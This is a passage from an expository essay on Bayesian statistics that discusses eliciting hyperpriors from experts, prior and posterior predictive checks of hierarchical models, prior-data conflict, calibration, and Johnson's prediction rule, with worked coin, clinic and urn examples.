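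The quartiles also don't determine the tails of the hyperprior. In this example, the log-Cauchy distribution gives about a 4 per cent probability to values of $k$ above 1,000, which would make the ten species almost exactly equally common. A log-normal distribution with the same quartiles gives those values a probability of less than one in a million. Good reported that moderate changes in the quartiles had little effect on his test and even less on his estimates. The statistician Tom Leonard objected that data can never rule out very large values of $k$, so the far tail of the hyperprior can affect the conclusions. Both could be right, since Good varied the quartiles and Leonard's objection concerned the tail.

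### Interviewing an expert about road surfaces

In 1980, Joseph Kadane, James Dickey, Robert Winkler and two colleagues published a much fuller method for regression models, which predict an outcome from several other variables. Garthwaite and Dickey mention road surfaces as a case where expert opinion is valuable, because nobody learns how long a surface lasts until ten years or more after it is laid. In a regression model of this case, a surface's expected life depends on its ingredients through unknown coefficients, and actual lives vary around it with an unknown variance. Averaging over a standard prior for these unknowns gives the lives of several surfaces a *multivariate t distribution*, which resembles a normal distribution but has longer tails. The tails get longer as the *degrees of freedom* decrease.

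The interviewer chooses several recipes and asks the expert for the median life of the surface under each. These medians determine the expert's best estimates of the coefficients. For each recipe, the expert then divides the upper half of the distribution into two equally probable parts, and divides the uppermost part twice more in the same way. This gives the 75th, 87.5th and 93.75th percentiles of the surface's life.

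Next, the interviewer asks the expert to imagine that a surface made from one recipe lasted a certain time, and to give new medians and upper quartiles for other recipes. The size of each change shows how closely the expert thinks the recipes are related. The interviewer then adds more imaginary results in stages. Kadane and colleagues never asked an expert to forget an earlier result, because they thought this would be too great a psychological burden. Finally, a computer converts the answers into a prior for the coefficients and the variance.

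The degrees of freedom, which reflect how much the expert knows about the variance, depend on the tails. Suppose the expert gives a median of 120 months and an upper quartile of 130. A 0.9375 quantile of 147.6 months then implies 3 degrees of freedom, 143.9 implies 10, and 142.7 implies infinitely many, which makes the distribution normal. An answer of 142 fits no t distribution. People are bad at judging tails, and Garthwaite and Dickey report that this step commonly produced extreme and implausible estimates.

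They replaced it with a question about two surfaces made from the same recipe. The expert gives a median for the difference between their lives, imagines that the actual difference was half that, and gives a new median for another such pair. Elfadaly and Garthwaite illustrate this in *Eliciting a Prior Distribution for the Error Variance in Normal Linear Models* with an initial median of 3.0 and an imaginary difference of 1.5. By their formula, a revised median of 2.58 implies 3 degrees of freedom, 2.87 implies 10, and 2.96 implies 30. Large degrees of freedom are again hard to tell apart, but the differences between them matter less because the prior is then close to normal.

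Some experts told the interviewers that a single imaginary result was too little to change their minds. Elfadaly and Garthwaite therefore use five sets of imaginary results, with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 differences. They calculate an estimate from each, let the expert reconsider any answer that looks inconsistent with the others, and take the geometric mean of the five estimates. Averaging should reduce random errors but not conservatism, because an expert who always revises too little will bias all five estimates in the same direction.

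### The top of the hierarchy

Novick thought that choosing a distribution for the final stage of a hierarchical model was difficult and usually unavoidable. Dickey disagreed, writing in a reply to Novick after a conference in 1979 that the method he had developed with Kadane could solve the problem immediately, at least in principle.

His argument applies to hierarchical models with normal distributions in which the variances have known ratios but an unknown overall size. In the clinic example, the variances for the overall average, the clinics and the patients might be in the ratio 1 to 4 to 9. The responses of several patients then have a multivariate t distribution, and the interview can elicit any such distribution. The interviewer can therefore question the expert without assuming a hierarchy, then find the hierarchical model whose predictions come closest to the elicited distribution.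 If even the closest model fits badly, perhaps because the expert thinks the clinics compete for the healthiest patients, then the hierarchy doesn't represent the expert's opinion.

This solves the problem for the overall average, because the expert's opinion about $\mu$ appears in the covariance between patients at different clinics, but it doesn't solve it for the spread between clinics. With fixed ratios, someone who sees a large gap between two clinics must also expect more variation among patients in the same clinic. Bob wouldn't, because he was unsure only about how much the clinics differ. The hyperprior on $\tau$ in the eight schools example expresses an opinion like Bob's, since the standard errors there are known and $\tau$ is not.

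### Stated probabilities as measurements

People's actual answers are rarely consistent with one another. Suppose the person with the coin says 0.60 for the first toss, 0.70 after a head and 0.50 after a tail. If they regard the tosses as exchangeable, the first two answers require the third to be 0.45. Winkler, Smith and Kulkarni (1978) suggested treating an expert's predictive distributions like a set of observations and fitting a model to them. If the three answers are equally reliable, the best-fitting beta prior is roughly Beta(2.5, 1.6), which implies 0.61, 0.69 and 0.49.

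Dickey (1980), in *Beliefs about beliefs*, modelled the errors in experts' judgements by assuming that the expert has a coherent opinion and that each stated probability measures it with random error. The typical error is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so if it is 0.05 for a probability of 0.5, it is 0.03 for a probability of 0.1 and about 0.01 for a probability of 0.01. For quantiles, he borrowed the formula for the error in estimating a population's quantiles from a random sample. With a normal distribution, this formula gives the 0.9375 quantile about 40 per cent of the weight of the median. Dickey admitted that there is no necessary connection between random samples and people's judgements, and wanted experiments to test his assumptions.

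DeGroot saw a contradiction in this. Inconsistent answers break the rules of probability, so it is unclear what true probabilities the statistician is trying to estimate. He asked whether we must assume "a coherent little man or woman inside each of us", and how anyone would know that the same interview would give the same result in the afternoon as in the morning. He said that statisticians were moving towards predicting observables, and that it seemed a step backwards to estimate probabilities that nobody can know and that might not exist.

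Dickey compared coherent opinions to ideal gases, which don't exist but are useful in physics. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a physicist can measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal, but nobody can independently observe an expert's true opinion. Dickey also wrote that people's opinions are not coherent at first and become coherent only as people deliberately apply the theory. If so, it is better to present the fitted prior as a proposal than as a measurement. The expert can look at 0.61, 0.69 and 0.49 and decide whether to adopt them.

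Novick's complaint was more practical: he thought Dickey had provided useful mathematics but ignored what psychologists knew about how people make such judgements. Dickey replied that his group had already published a working procedure, and that a recent version of Novick's own software included it. Later work supports Novick. When Garthwaite and Dickey revised the procedure, they relied on psychological research to decide which questions to drop. They also cite evidence that how well people make these judgements depends on the task. When weather forecasters gave 50 per cent intervals for the next day's temperatures, the intervals contained the actual temperature about half the time. Most other people gave intervals that were too narrow, but in one of Garthwaite's experiments, people who predicted an outcome from a single variable made them too wide.

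### Fitting by simulation

The 1980 method needs a model with a convenient formula for its predictive distribution, but simulation removes this restriction. A computer starts with trial values of the hyperparameters, draws parameters from the resulting prior, simulates data, and calculates the answers someone with this prior would give. It then adjusts the hyperparameters to bring those answers closer to the expert's. For the coin, it might start with the flat prior, which implies answers of 0.50 and 0.67. It would end at Beta(1.8, 1.2), which implies exactly 0.60 and 0.70.

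In *elicito*, Bockting and Bürkner (2025) provide software for this approach, which they developed with Stefan Radev. The expert can answer questions about parameters, observables or quantities in between, and the statistician can choose the type of prior. *Expert-elicitation method for non-parametric joint priors using normalizing flows* (Bockting, Radev and Bürkner, 2024) extends the approach to priors with no fixed shape. A normalizing flow is a neural network that transforms a simple distribution into a more complicated one, and the method trains it until the simulated answers match the expert's.

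A *joint* prior can express connections between parameters. Hartmann and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution*, note that interviewers usually ask about one parameter at a time and give each its own independent prior. In the salmon example, someone who knows roughly how many fish the counter records each hour should think that the smaller the share it detects, the more fish are passing. Independent priors for the number of fish and the detection probability can't represent this opinion.

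Bockting, Radev and Bürkner tested their method in simulations, where a computer plays the expert and the correct prior is known. Such tests can show whether the fitting works, but not whether people can answer the questions, since a simulated expert doesn't get tired or revise its judgments too little. Mikkola, Martin, Chandramouli and colleagues (2021), in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, found that despite decades of research, statisticians still lacked practical tools they would routinely use.

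*PriorWeaver* (2025) takes a more visual approach, in which analysts build a data set that looks the way they expect real data to look, and the software derives a prior from it. They then check the prior by simulating data from it, and revise it if those data seem wrong. This is probably easier than answering questions about quantiles, but a single data set contains little information about a hyperprior. For example, an imaginary table of patients from several clinics shows how much the analyst expects patients and clinics to vary, but it has only one overall average, so it doesn't show how unsure the analyst is about that average.

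### When several hyperpriors fit

A finite number of bets or interview answers usually leaves a prior undetermined. Answers of 0.60 for heads on the first toss and 0.70 for heads after one head fit a Beta(1.8, 1.2) prior, but they also fit a prior that gives probability 0.6 to a bias of 0.8 and probability 0.4 to a bias of 0.3. After two heads, the probability of another head is 0.760 under the first prior and 0.757 under the second. After ten heads, the probabilities are 0.91 and 0.80.

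Hyperpriors can be even harder to distinguish. The three answers about the mint fit a concentration of exactly 5, but they fit equally well if the person thinks $\kappa$ is equally likely to be 3 or 11, whatever the mint's average bias. The two opinions imply different prices for a ticket that pays a dollar if two coins, tossed twice each, both show one head and one tail. But the prices are 13.4 and 13.5 cents, and no interviewer could expect a person to notice the difference.

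Choosing a family of distributions in advance removes the ambiguity, but it adds information that the expert did not provide. Asking further questions is better, as long as the answers depend on which of the competing hyperpriors the expert holds. In this case, the interviewer could describe many coins from a mint whose average bias is 0.6, each tossed a hundred times, and ask how much the number of heads will vary from coin to coin. Someone certain that $\kappa$ is 5 should expect a standard deviation of about 20 heads. The other person should expect either 15 or 25, without knowing which.

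The scale of the quantity people are asked about also matters. *Why won't you cheat with me?* argues that people can easily have opinions about a standard deviation but not about a variance, which here would be in squared heads. The post also describes models of a curve that moves up or down at random at each step along a grid. If a statistician makes the grid ten times finer, the parameter that controls the size of the steps must be ten times larger to describe the same curve. A hyperprior chosen for the old grid would then express a different opinion, whereas an opinion about how much the curve varies overall would stay the same.

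## Can data count against a hyperprior?

A person who states a hyperprior also commits to a probability for every set of data they might see. If they then see data they thought extremely improbable, it is natural to suspect the hyperprior. Statisticians have several ways to measure this suspicion, but a strict follower of de Finetti would question whether the suspicion makes sense, because no event can prove a coherent opinion wrong.

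### Ten heads in ten tosses

The statistician George Box proposed the basic method in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980). He counted the prior as part of the model, so that a model is a joint distribution of the parameters $\theta$ and the data $y$, and split it into two factors:

$$p(y,\theta)=p(\theta\mid y)\,p(y),\qquad p(y)=\int p(y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

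The first factor is the posterior distribution, which Bayesians use to estimate parameters. It is calculated assuming the model is correct, so it can't show whether the model is any good, but the second factor, the prior predictive distribution, can. Box (1982), in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, called the two tasks estimation and criticism, and blamed many of his colleagues' quarrels on the hope that one kind of inference could do both. Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, said a statistician should rely on the posterior only if the predictive check has not discredited the model.

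Box's *prior predictive check* adds up the predictive probabilities of all results that are no more probable than the one observed. A small total is a reason to doubt the model. One of his examples has ten trials and a beta prior with $a=4$ and $b=16$, so the expected success rate is 0.2. Three successes give a total of 0.49, which is no cause for concern, but eight would give 0.0013.

Now suppose a coin lands heads ten times in ten tosses. Carla had a flat prior over its bias, and Dan had a Beta(50, 50) prior because he was fairly sure the coin was close to fair. Carla's probability for ten heads was 1/11. Dan's was

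$$\frac{50}{100}\times\frac{51}{101}\times\dots\times\frac{59}{109}\approx0.0015.$$

| | Carla: flat | Dan: Beta(50, 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of ten heads | 0.0909 | 0.0015 |
| Total in Box's check | 1 | 0.0029 |
| Logarithmic score | −2.40 | −6.52 |

Carla thought every number of heads from 0 to 10 equally probable, so no result could have surprised her, and her total is 1. For Dan, only ten tails would have been as improbable as ten heads. The last row uses another strictly proper scoring rule, in which the score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster assigned to what happened. Carla gave ten heads about 62 times the probability that Dan did, and the logarithm of that ratio is the difference of 4.12 between their scores.

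This ratio is also the return on a bet. Suppose Dan sells tickets on each of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses. Each ticket pays one dollar if its sequence occurs, and Dan sets its price equal to his probability for that sequence. Carla divides a dollar among the sequences in proportion to her own probabilities. She spends about 9 cents on ten heads, at 0.15 cents a ticket, and receives 62 dollars if ten heads come up. Dan considered every ticket fairly priced, so he has no grounds to object to the terms, and the tosses settle the bet without anyone learning the coin's bias.

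### Using the data twice

Box's check requires a prior whose total probability is 1. Many default priors, such as a flat curve over all positive numbers, have an infinite total, so they give no prior predictive distribution. Irwin Guttman in 1967 and Donald Rubin in 1984 avoided this problem by using the posterior instead. In a *posterior predictive check*, the statistician fits the model, draws parameter values from the posterior, and simulates new data sets from them. The posterior predictive p-value is the proportion of simulated data sets in which some chosen feature, such as the largest observation, is at least as extreme as in the real data. Gelman, Xiao-Li Meng and Hal Stern extended the method in 1996 to features that depend on the parameters as well as the data.

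The statistician now uses the real data twice, to fit the model and to test it. A person with a Beta(5, 5) prior gives ten heads in ten tosses a probability of 0.011. After seeing ten heads, they have a Beta(15, 5) distribution and give another ten heads a probability of 0.098, so the same result is about nine times as probable once they have learned from it.

The effect can be much larger. Bayarri and Castellanos (2007), in *Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models*, simulated eight groups of twelve observations and tested the false hypothesis that the groups' true averages vary around zero. All eight observed averages were between 1.5 and 3.7, yet the posterior predictive p-value for the overall average was 0.32, which does not suggest a problem. The fitted model had placed each group's true average near its observed one, so the simulated data resembled the real data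 even though the hypothesis was false. Moving the observations further from zero would not reveal the problem, because the p-value would tend towards about one half.

Gelman (2007), in *Comment*, defended the method. He took a p-value of 0.2 to mean only that, under the model, 20 per cent of future data sets would be at least as extreme as the observed one. He made the same reply to the epidemiologist Sander Greenland in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (2014). He also said that the aim is to find out where a model fails and whether the failure matters, not to reject false models, since he assumes that every model is false. In one of his examples, 12.6 per cent of a set of elections had switched parties, while 95 per cent of the simulated sets had between 13.0 and 14.3 per cent. The model was off by only about one percentage point, so Gelman was not concerned.

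Bayarri and Castellanos (2007), in *Rejoinder*, answered that a method that gives values near 0.5 for an obviously wrong model is a bad one, and that passing such a test should not give anyone much confidence. Gelman is right about what the number means, but people who run a check usually want some reassurance if the model passes, and a value of 0.32 for those eight groups offers very little.

### Checking the second level

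Bayarri and Castellanos were mainly interested in the second level of a hierarchical model, the distribution that the groups' parameters come from. In one simulation, four groups had true averages drawn from a normal distribution centered on 1, and the fifth group's true average was drawn from one centered on 5. The observed averages were 1.56, 0.64, 1.98, 0.01 and 6.96. They tested the assumption that all five true averages came from one normal distribution, using the largest observed average as the test statistic.

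The posterior predictive p-value was 0.41. A second method estimates the hyperparameters from the data, treats the estimates as exact, and simulates new groups, and this gave 0.13. The method they recommended gave 0.01. It removes the information in the chosen feature $t$ before fitting the model, by dividing it out of the likelihood:

$$p(\theta\mid y\text{ without }t)\;\propto\;\frac{p(y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(t\mid\theta)}.$$

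The largest average then does not affect how large an average the model predicts. In a further test, Bayarri and Castellanos simulated a thousand data sets, each with ten groups whose true averages followed a skewed, log-normal distribution. Their method gave a p-value of 0.05 or less in 42 per cent of the data sets, the method with estimated hyperparameters in 6 per cent, and the posterior predictive check in none.

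They also used real data on open-heart surgery performed on children under one year old at twelve English hospitals between 1991 and 1995. The data have the same structure as the coins from one mint, with the hospitals' death rates in place of the coins' biases. For the highest death rate, at Bristol, the posterior predictive p-value was 0.23. Estimating the hyperparameters gave 0.03, and the recommended method gave less than 0.005. A method by Marshall and Spiegelhalter, which compares each hospital's results with a prediction from the other eleven, also gave Bristol less than 0.005 and gave every other hospital at least 0.17. But it produces twelve p-values, and the more tests a statistician runs, the more likely one of them is to look alarming by chance.

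Gelman thought the second method did better than the standard posterior predictive check because it simulated new groups, not because it treated the hyperparameter estimates as exact. He recommended simulating new groups while still allowing for uncertainty about the hyperparameters. Bayarri and Castellanos replied that ignoring this uncertainty helps because it makes the predictions too narrow, which partly cancels the effect of using the data twice.

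None of this tests a hyperprior directly. Bayarri and Castellanos deliberately used default hyperpriors that integrate to infinity, and the checks tested whether a normal or beta distribution fit the groups. The choice of hyperprior can still change a check's result. Anthony O'Hagan devised a measure of conflict between a group's own data and what the rest of the model implies about that group. Values below 1 indicate no conflict, and values of 4 or more indicate clear conflict. He tried it on five groups, four with averages between 1.3 and 1.7 and one with an average of 4.44. The last group scored 4.81 with O'Hagan's own priors but only 1.36 with the default ones, because a vague hyperprior allows for such large differences between groups that an average of 4.44 is unsurprising.

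### A bad hyperprior or a bad model?

A direct test of a hyperprior has to use Box's check. Ann was certain that the variance between clinics, $\tau^2$, was 4, while Bob thought it equally likely to be 1 or 7. Suppose there are ten clinics, each with so many patients that its average is known almost exactly, and both Ann and Bob know that the overall average is 100. They both expect the squared differences between the ten clinics' averages and 100 to add up to 40, but the total turns out to be 100.

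Ann gave a total of 100 or more a probability of 0.005, while Bob gave it 0.08. The ten averages were also about six times more probable under Bob's hyperprior than under Ann's, so they count against hers. Nobody needed to observe $\tau^2$ to find this out.

But the total would also be 100 if one clinic's average were 110 and the other nine were exactly 100. In that case, the problem is more likely to be the assumption that clinics follow a normal distribution. Bayarri and Castellanos gave this as a reason to avoid informative priors when checking a model. *A limit result for the prior predictive applied to checking for prior-data conflict* makes a similar criticism of Box's and Gelman's methods, which both test the prior and the rest of the model together.

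*Checking for Prior-Data Conflict* (Evans and Moshonov, 2006) shows how to test the prior separately from the model, for some models. If tosses are independent given the coin's bias, all orders with the same number of heads are equally probable, whatever the prior. The order of the tosses can therefore be used to test the model, and the number of heads to test the prior. Five heads in ten tosses would not surprise Carla or Dan, but if heads and tails alternated perfectly, both should suspect the model. Ten heads can occur in only one order, so under this method they can count only against the prior, even though a coin that tended to repeat its last result could also produce them.

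For a hierarchical model, Evans and Moshonov recommended checking first the model for individual observations, then the distribution of the groups, and then the hyperprior. With normal groups and a known centre, the last check uses the sum of squares that separated Ann from Bob. The second check is useless in this case because, once the sum is fixed, every way of dividing it among the clinics is equally probable under the model. A single clinic at 110 therefore passes. To catch it, the statistician has to check a more informative feature, such as the largest average.

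Evans (2007), in *Comment*, related this approach to the second-level checks. Bayarri and Castellanos found the approach too limited, because many models lack the data summaries it needs. Nott, Seah and colleagues (2019), in *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking*, instead embed the prior in a larger family and test whether moving it in a particular direction would make the data more probable. For Dan, the family might be all the Beta($c$, $c$) priors, with $c$ now at 50. Ten heads have a probability of 0.0015 at $c=50$, 0.011 at $c=5$ and 0.091 at $c=1$, which suggests that he was too sure of himself. Trying several families can suggest what is wrong with the prior.

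Finding out whether the prior or the model is at fault matters because more data eventually outweigh almost any prior but can't fix a bad model. After ten heads, the most probable bias is 0.55 for Dan and 1 for Carla. After 4,800 tosses, their most probable biases could differ by at most 0.01, whatever the results.

### Can an improbable event refute a sincere opinion?

Dan could say that he always knew ten heads were possible but improbable, and that they happened. His price for heads on the next toss has risen from 50 cents to about 55, as Bayes' theorem requires. De Finetti would have asked nothing more of him. Evans and Moshonov accepted that Dan might keep his prior, but said that he should still want to know about the conflict, and that anyone else who plans to use his conclusions certainly should.

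Dennis Lindley, who largely followed de Finetti, objected to Box in more detail in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* (1980), pointing out that all data are unusual in some way. Any particular sequence of ten tosses of a fair coin has a probability of 1/1,024. He compared two sequences of 0s and 1s that a scientist had expected to be random. The first alternates, starting with a 1, and the second has 1s in the prime-numbered places and 0s everywhere else. Both are equally improbable under the scientist's model, but only the first should make the scientist doubt it, because an alternating process is plausible and one that picks out primes isn't. On Lindley's view, improbable data count against a model only if some reasonable rival makes them more probable.

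The coin example shows why the rival has to be reasonable. Someone certain that the coin had two heads would have given ten heads a probability of 1, which is 11 times Carla's probability and almost 700 times Dan's. But if Dan had put the odds of a two-headed coin at one in a million, ten heads would raise them only to about 700 in a million, and he could still ignore the possibility.

Lindley also repeated a complaint by Harold Jeffreys, that Box's totals include results that might have happened but didn't. Evans and Moshonov's own examples show the problem. Suppose somebody with a flat prior sees 99 tails and then a head. If they had planned to toss the coin 100 times, the check gives 1, as it always does for a flat prior when the number of tosses is fixed. If they had planned to stop at the first head, it gives 0.01. Evans and Moshonov reply that a flat prior doesn't suit the second plan,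 because it makes a coin that never lands heads a serious possibility, and with such a coin the experiment would never end. That is a fair defence of their method, but Jeffreys's complaint doesn't apply to the ratio between two people's probabilities for the data, which is the same under both plans.

Box replied to Lindley that scientists can't list all the rival models in advance, so they need a way to notice that a model has failed before they have thought of a better one. Lindley partly conceded this when he wrote that the first doubts usually arise informally, for instance when somebody plots the errors. They seem to disagree mainly about what to call this stage. Box considered it a second kind of inference, with its own theory, whereas Lindley considered it a prompt to think of an alternative and then apply Bayes' theorem.

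Lindley's position keeps the whole betting definition, but it means that data can never count against a hyperprior by itself, only against one hyperprior in favour of another. Box kept the predictive probabilities, which people can bet on, but added a rule that a small total should cast doubt on the model. That rule doesn't follow from coherence.

### Learning that tosses are not exchangeable

A deeper difficulty is that someone who judges tosses exchangeable has decided in advance that their order is irrelevant, so no order can change their mind. If ten tosses alternate between heads and tails, ending with a tail, a person with a flat prior still gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss, and would do the same after a thousand alternating tosses. In *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, Gelman and Hennig (2015) list clear conditions for testing and falsification among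 the virtues of a good analysis, but a judgment of exchangeability includes no conditions under which the order of the tosses would count against it.

Lindley's remedy was to avoid giving any possibility zero probability. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's advice to the Church of Scotland to remember that it might be wrong. Suppose the person had given a probability of 0.001 to a process that strictly alternates between heads and tails and is equally likely to start with either. That process gives the ten tosses a probability of 1/2, while the exchangeable model gives them 1/2,772. The probability of alternation therefore rises from 0.001 to 0.58, and the probability of heads on the next toss becomes 0.79.

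The rule has almost no effect until it is needed, because a reserve of one in a thousand can change the probability of any event by at most 0.001. But the person must have thought of alternation beforehand. Lindley admitted that a model that allows for alternation would still miss a repeating pattern of three, that a larger model would miss something else, and so on. He thought that, in practice, scientists work with a simple model and stay ready to abandon it.

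He also allowed them to change their minds in ways Bayes' theorem does not dictate. A person may decide today what they would think if it rained tomorrow, then think something else when it does rain, because the experience includes things they hadn't considered, such as wet clothes. They must honour the bets they have already made, but they can quote new prices for later ones. This would let Randolph's experimenter admit a mistake and choose a new prior after one red ball. The concession is sensible, but it means the original hyperprior no longer determines what the person should think after seeing the data.

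### One value, however much data

A critic who identifies probability with frequency has the simpler objection that the data contain only one value of whatever parameter is at the top of the hierarchy.

This limits how strongly data can count against a hyperprior, but they can still do so. Suppose Carla and Dan toss their coin forever and the proportion of heads settles at one half. The ratio between their probabilities for the whole record approaches the ratio between the heights of their priors at 0.5, which is about 8 to 1 in Dan's favour. If the proportion settled at 0.9, the data would favour Carla overwhelmingly, because Dan's prior is almost zero there. Similarly, if data from an unlimited number of clinics established that $\tau^2$ was exactly 7, they would favour Bob, who gave that value a probability of 1/2, over someone who gave it 1/10, but by no more than 5 to 1.

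Box's check has a similar limit. Evans and Moshonov show that for a normal average, the check's p-value approaches, as the sample grows, the prior probability of values at least as far from the prior's centre as the true one. Unlimited data can therefore show that the true value lies in the prior's tail, but not whether that tail has the right shape.

More values of $\tau$ would help to test a hyperprior on it. Gelman and Hennig suggest that some assumptions make sense if one imagines the present problem as a draw from a population of similar problems. A statistician who had analysed hundreds of coaching experiments could compare the hyperprior with the values of $\tau$ estimated in them, but would first have to decide which experiments were similar enough to count.

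### The model as a hypothesis

Gelman and the statistician Cosma Shalizi avoid the dispute about refuting opinions by denying that a prior has to be anyone's opinion. They treat the entire model, including its priors and hyperpriors, as a hypothesis that nobody has to believe, either before or after it is tested. Researchers test the model by comparing what it implies about data with the data they observe, and they change it if the two differ in a way that matters.

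This suits default hyperpriors, which few people would defend as sincere opinions. It also explains why a failed check can be useful, since the failure may suggest a better model.

This approach gives up the link between the probabilities and a person who holds them. Nobody then has to bet at the prices they imply, so the threat of a certain loss no longer explains why the probabilities should obey the rules of probability. The hyperprior gets its empirical content from the predictions of the model as a whole. But Gelman also wrote that when people choose a prior for convenience, they often have little interest in checking whether it fits the data. His usual checks start from the posterior, where the data have already corrected some of the hyperprior's faults, so the checks are not designed to find those faults.

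### Judging forecasts in sequence

Philip Dawid's answer stays closer to betting. He proposes judging the successive forecasts a person makes with a distribution over something hidden, instead of testing the distribution itself. Each forecast is a price for a bet that the next toss will settle. As the coin kept landing heads, Carla's probabilities for the next head were 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 10/11, while Dan's rose from 0.500 to 0.541. Multiplying each list gives 1/11 and 0.0015, the same prior predictive probabilities as before, so each person's logarithmic score for the whole series is the sum of their scores for the separate tosses.

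A forecaster is *calibrated* if, of the events to which they give a probability of 0.7, about 70 per cent happen, and likewise for every other probability. According to Lindley, Dawid proved in 1980 that every coherent person is certain of being calibrated in the long run.

The theorem establishes only that the forecaster is certain of being calibrated. Someone convinced that a coin is fair will still say 0.5 after a hundred tails in a row, and will still be certain of being calibrated in the long run, because they considered such a streak almost impossible. A second person need not share that confidence. Lindley thought each should be certain that the other would be calibrated, but this again requires that neither rules out what the other considers possible.

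This puts a coherent person in an awkward position if their forecasts keep missing, because they were certain that would not happen. De Finetti could still say that nothing has refuted them, since any finite run of misses had some probability. But they can no longer treat the record as irrelevant to how they forecast, though de Finetti's rules allowed them to.

DeGroot studied forecasters who try to correct themselves in this way. In a paper in the volume edited by Bernardo and colleagues, he imagined a statistician who tends to state distributions that are too wide or too narrow, and who adjusts the next one after seeing each result. The bias disappears if the squared errors, measured in units of the stated variance, average 1. DeGroot wanted to say that this would happen if the "actual" distribution of the results matched the stated one, but wondered in what sense the results had any distribution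 apart from the statistician's own. He could say only that the squared errors average 1 if the bias disappears, and vice versa, which he admitted was circular.

Calibration also depends little on hyperpriors in the long run. Two people with different hyperpriors for a mint will make almost the same forecasts once they have seen enough of its coins, provided neither has ruled out the truth. From then on, either both are calibrated or neither is. Their hyperpriors mainly affect the early forecasts, and this difference remains in the total score but disappears from a long-run frequency. Dawid's approach therefore keeps the bets but judges people on their record as well as their coherence. It judges a hyperprior only by the score of its forecasts.

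## Are parameters anything more than aids to prediction?

De Finetti and Savage let statisticians use parameters as steps in a calculation, as long as the result concerned observables. *Predictivism* extends this into the general view that inference should be stated in terms of observables, with parameters at most as intermediate steps. *The diachronic Bayesian* (Vovk, 2024) quotes Lindley's advice to concentrate "not on Greek letters", which usually stand for parameters, "but on the Roman letters", which usually stand for data. Geisser called parameters "artificial constructs" and thought that predicting observables mattered far more than estimating parameters.

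Their opponents reply that some Greek letters stand for things in the world, such as the speed at which the universe expands.

### Johnson's rule

If parameters are only intermediate steps, it should be possible to leave them out. The Cambridge philosopher W. E. Johnson found a way to do this in an article published posthumously in 1932. He only sketched the proof, and Zabell (1984) completed it in *W. E. Johnson's "Sufficientness" Postulate*.

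Suppose we draw red, white and black balls. Johnson assumed that the draws are exchangeable, an idea he had published in 1924, before de Finetti's work on it. He also assumed that after $N$ draws, the probability of red on the next draw depends only on $N$ and the number of reds so far, not on how the other draws divide between white and black.

Write $f_r(n_r)$ for the probability of red after $n_r$ reds, and similarly for white. Now suppose that one of the earlier draws had been red instead of white. The probability of black stays the same and the three probabilities must still add up to 1, so red gains exactly what white loses:

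$$f_r(n_r+1)-f_r(n_r)=f_w(n_w)-f_w(n_w-1).$$

The left-hand side depends only on the number of reds and the right-hand side only on the number of whites. Since black can take up the remaining draws, these two numbers can vary separately, and the equation can hold only if both sides equal the same constant. Each extra red therefore raises the probability of red by the same amount. If the person also treats the colours alike, and learns anything at all from the draws, the probability of category $i$ must be

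$$\frac{n_i+k}{N+tk},$$

where $t$ is the number of categories. Exchangeability keeps $k$ the same as $N$ grows.

Good wanted a hyperprior on $k$ in this formula, but Johnson derived it without mentioning a parameter. For an endless series of draws, the formula still implies a prior, the symmetric *Dirichlet distribution*, which extends the beta distribution to several categories and has a density proportional to $p_1^{k-1}p_2^{k-1}\cdots p_t^{k-1}$. With three colours and $k=1$, Johnson's rule gives the sequence red, red, white a probability of $\tfrac13\times\tfrac24\times\tfrac15=\tfrac1{30}$. Averaging $p_r^2\,p_w$ over the Dirichlet prior, which is flat when $k=1$, gives the same probability.

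A Pólya urn, which gains a ball of the drawn colour at each draw, carries out Johnson's rule mechanically. If it starts with one ball of each of three colours, then after $N$ draws it holds $n_i+1$ balls of colour $i$ out of $N+3$, which matches the rule with $k=1$. Starting with ten balls of each colour gives $k=10$, and a first red then raises the probability of another from 0.333 to only 0.355, compared with 0.5 when $k=1$. De Finetti called the fixed proportions mythical in this case. He pointed out that a hidden urn with the right composition would have to contain, before the first draw, the proportions that the Pólya urn would approach only after endless additions. The Pólya urn would need more balls than there are atoms in the world long before that.

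The rule also covers some opinions that no prior can represent. Suppose an urn holds five balls of each of three colours, and we draw without replacement. The probability that the next ball is red is $(5-n_r)/(15-N)$, which is Johnson's formula with $k=-5$ and applies until the urn is empty. Diaconis's urn, with one white ball and one black ball, is the case $k=-1$.

For a coin, however, Johnson's second assumption is empty. The number of heads and the number of tosses already fix the number of tails, so there is no further information to ignore. To get the formula with two categories, we have to assume directly that the probability of heads on the next toss rises linearly with the number of heads so far. That is an opinion about tosses, but it is hard to see why anyone would hold it other than to get a convenient beta prior.

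Johnson did not expect the assumption to suit every problem, and Good explained what it leaves out. Suppose someone thinks that $k$ is equally likely to be 1 or 10, and then sees six reds in twelve draws. They should pay 40 cents for a one-dollar ticket on red if the other six draws are three whites and three blacks, but 45 cents if all six are white. The more uneven counts make the smaller $k$ more probable, and past draws are a better guide when $k$ is small. Johnson's assumption rules out this difference in price. A hyperprior on $k$ therefore has an observable effect on the prices, because it makes the probability of red depend on how the other draws divide among the other colours.

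The philosopher Rudolf Carnap later reproduced much of Johnson's work without knowing of it. He at first assumed both the restriction on what the probability may depend on and the formula that follows from it. John Kemeny soon showed that the two are equivalent when there are more than two categories.

### Choosing the predictions directly

Johnson's formula is only one possible prediction rule. Fortini and Petrone give the two general conditions under which a rule makes an infinite sequence exchangeable. The order of past results must not affect the next prediction, and, given the past, the next two results must have the same joint probability in either order. A forecaster who gives recent tosses more weight breaks the first condition.

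For a finite sequence, there is a simpler recipe. Lad and Sanfilippo (2019), in *Predictive distributions that mimic frequencies over a restricted subdomain*, start from the probability $p_a$ that a person would give the last of $N+1$ events after seeing $a$ successes in the first $N$. If $q_a$ is the probability of $a$ successes in all $N+1$ events, then

$$\frac{q_{a+1}}{q_a}=\frac{N+1-a}{a+1}\times\frac{p_a}{1-p_a}.$$

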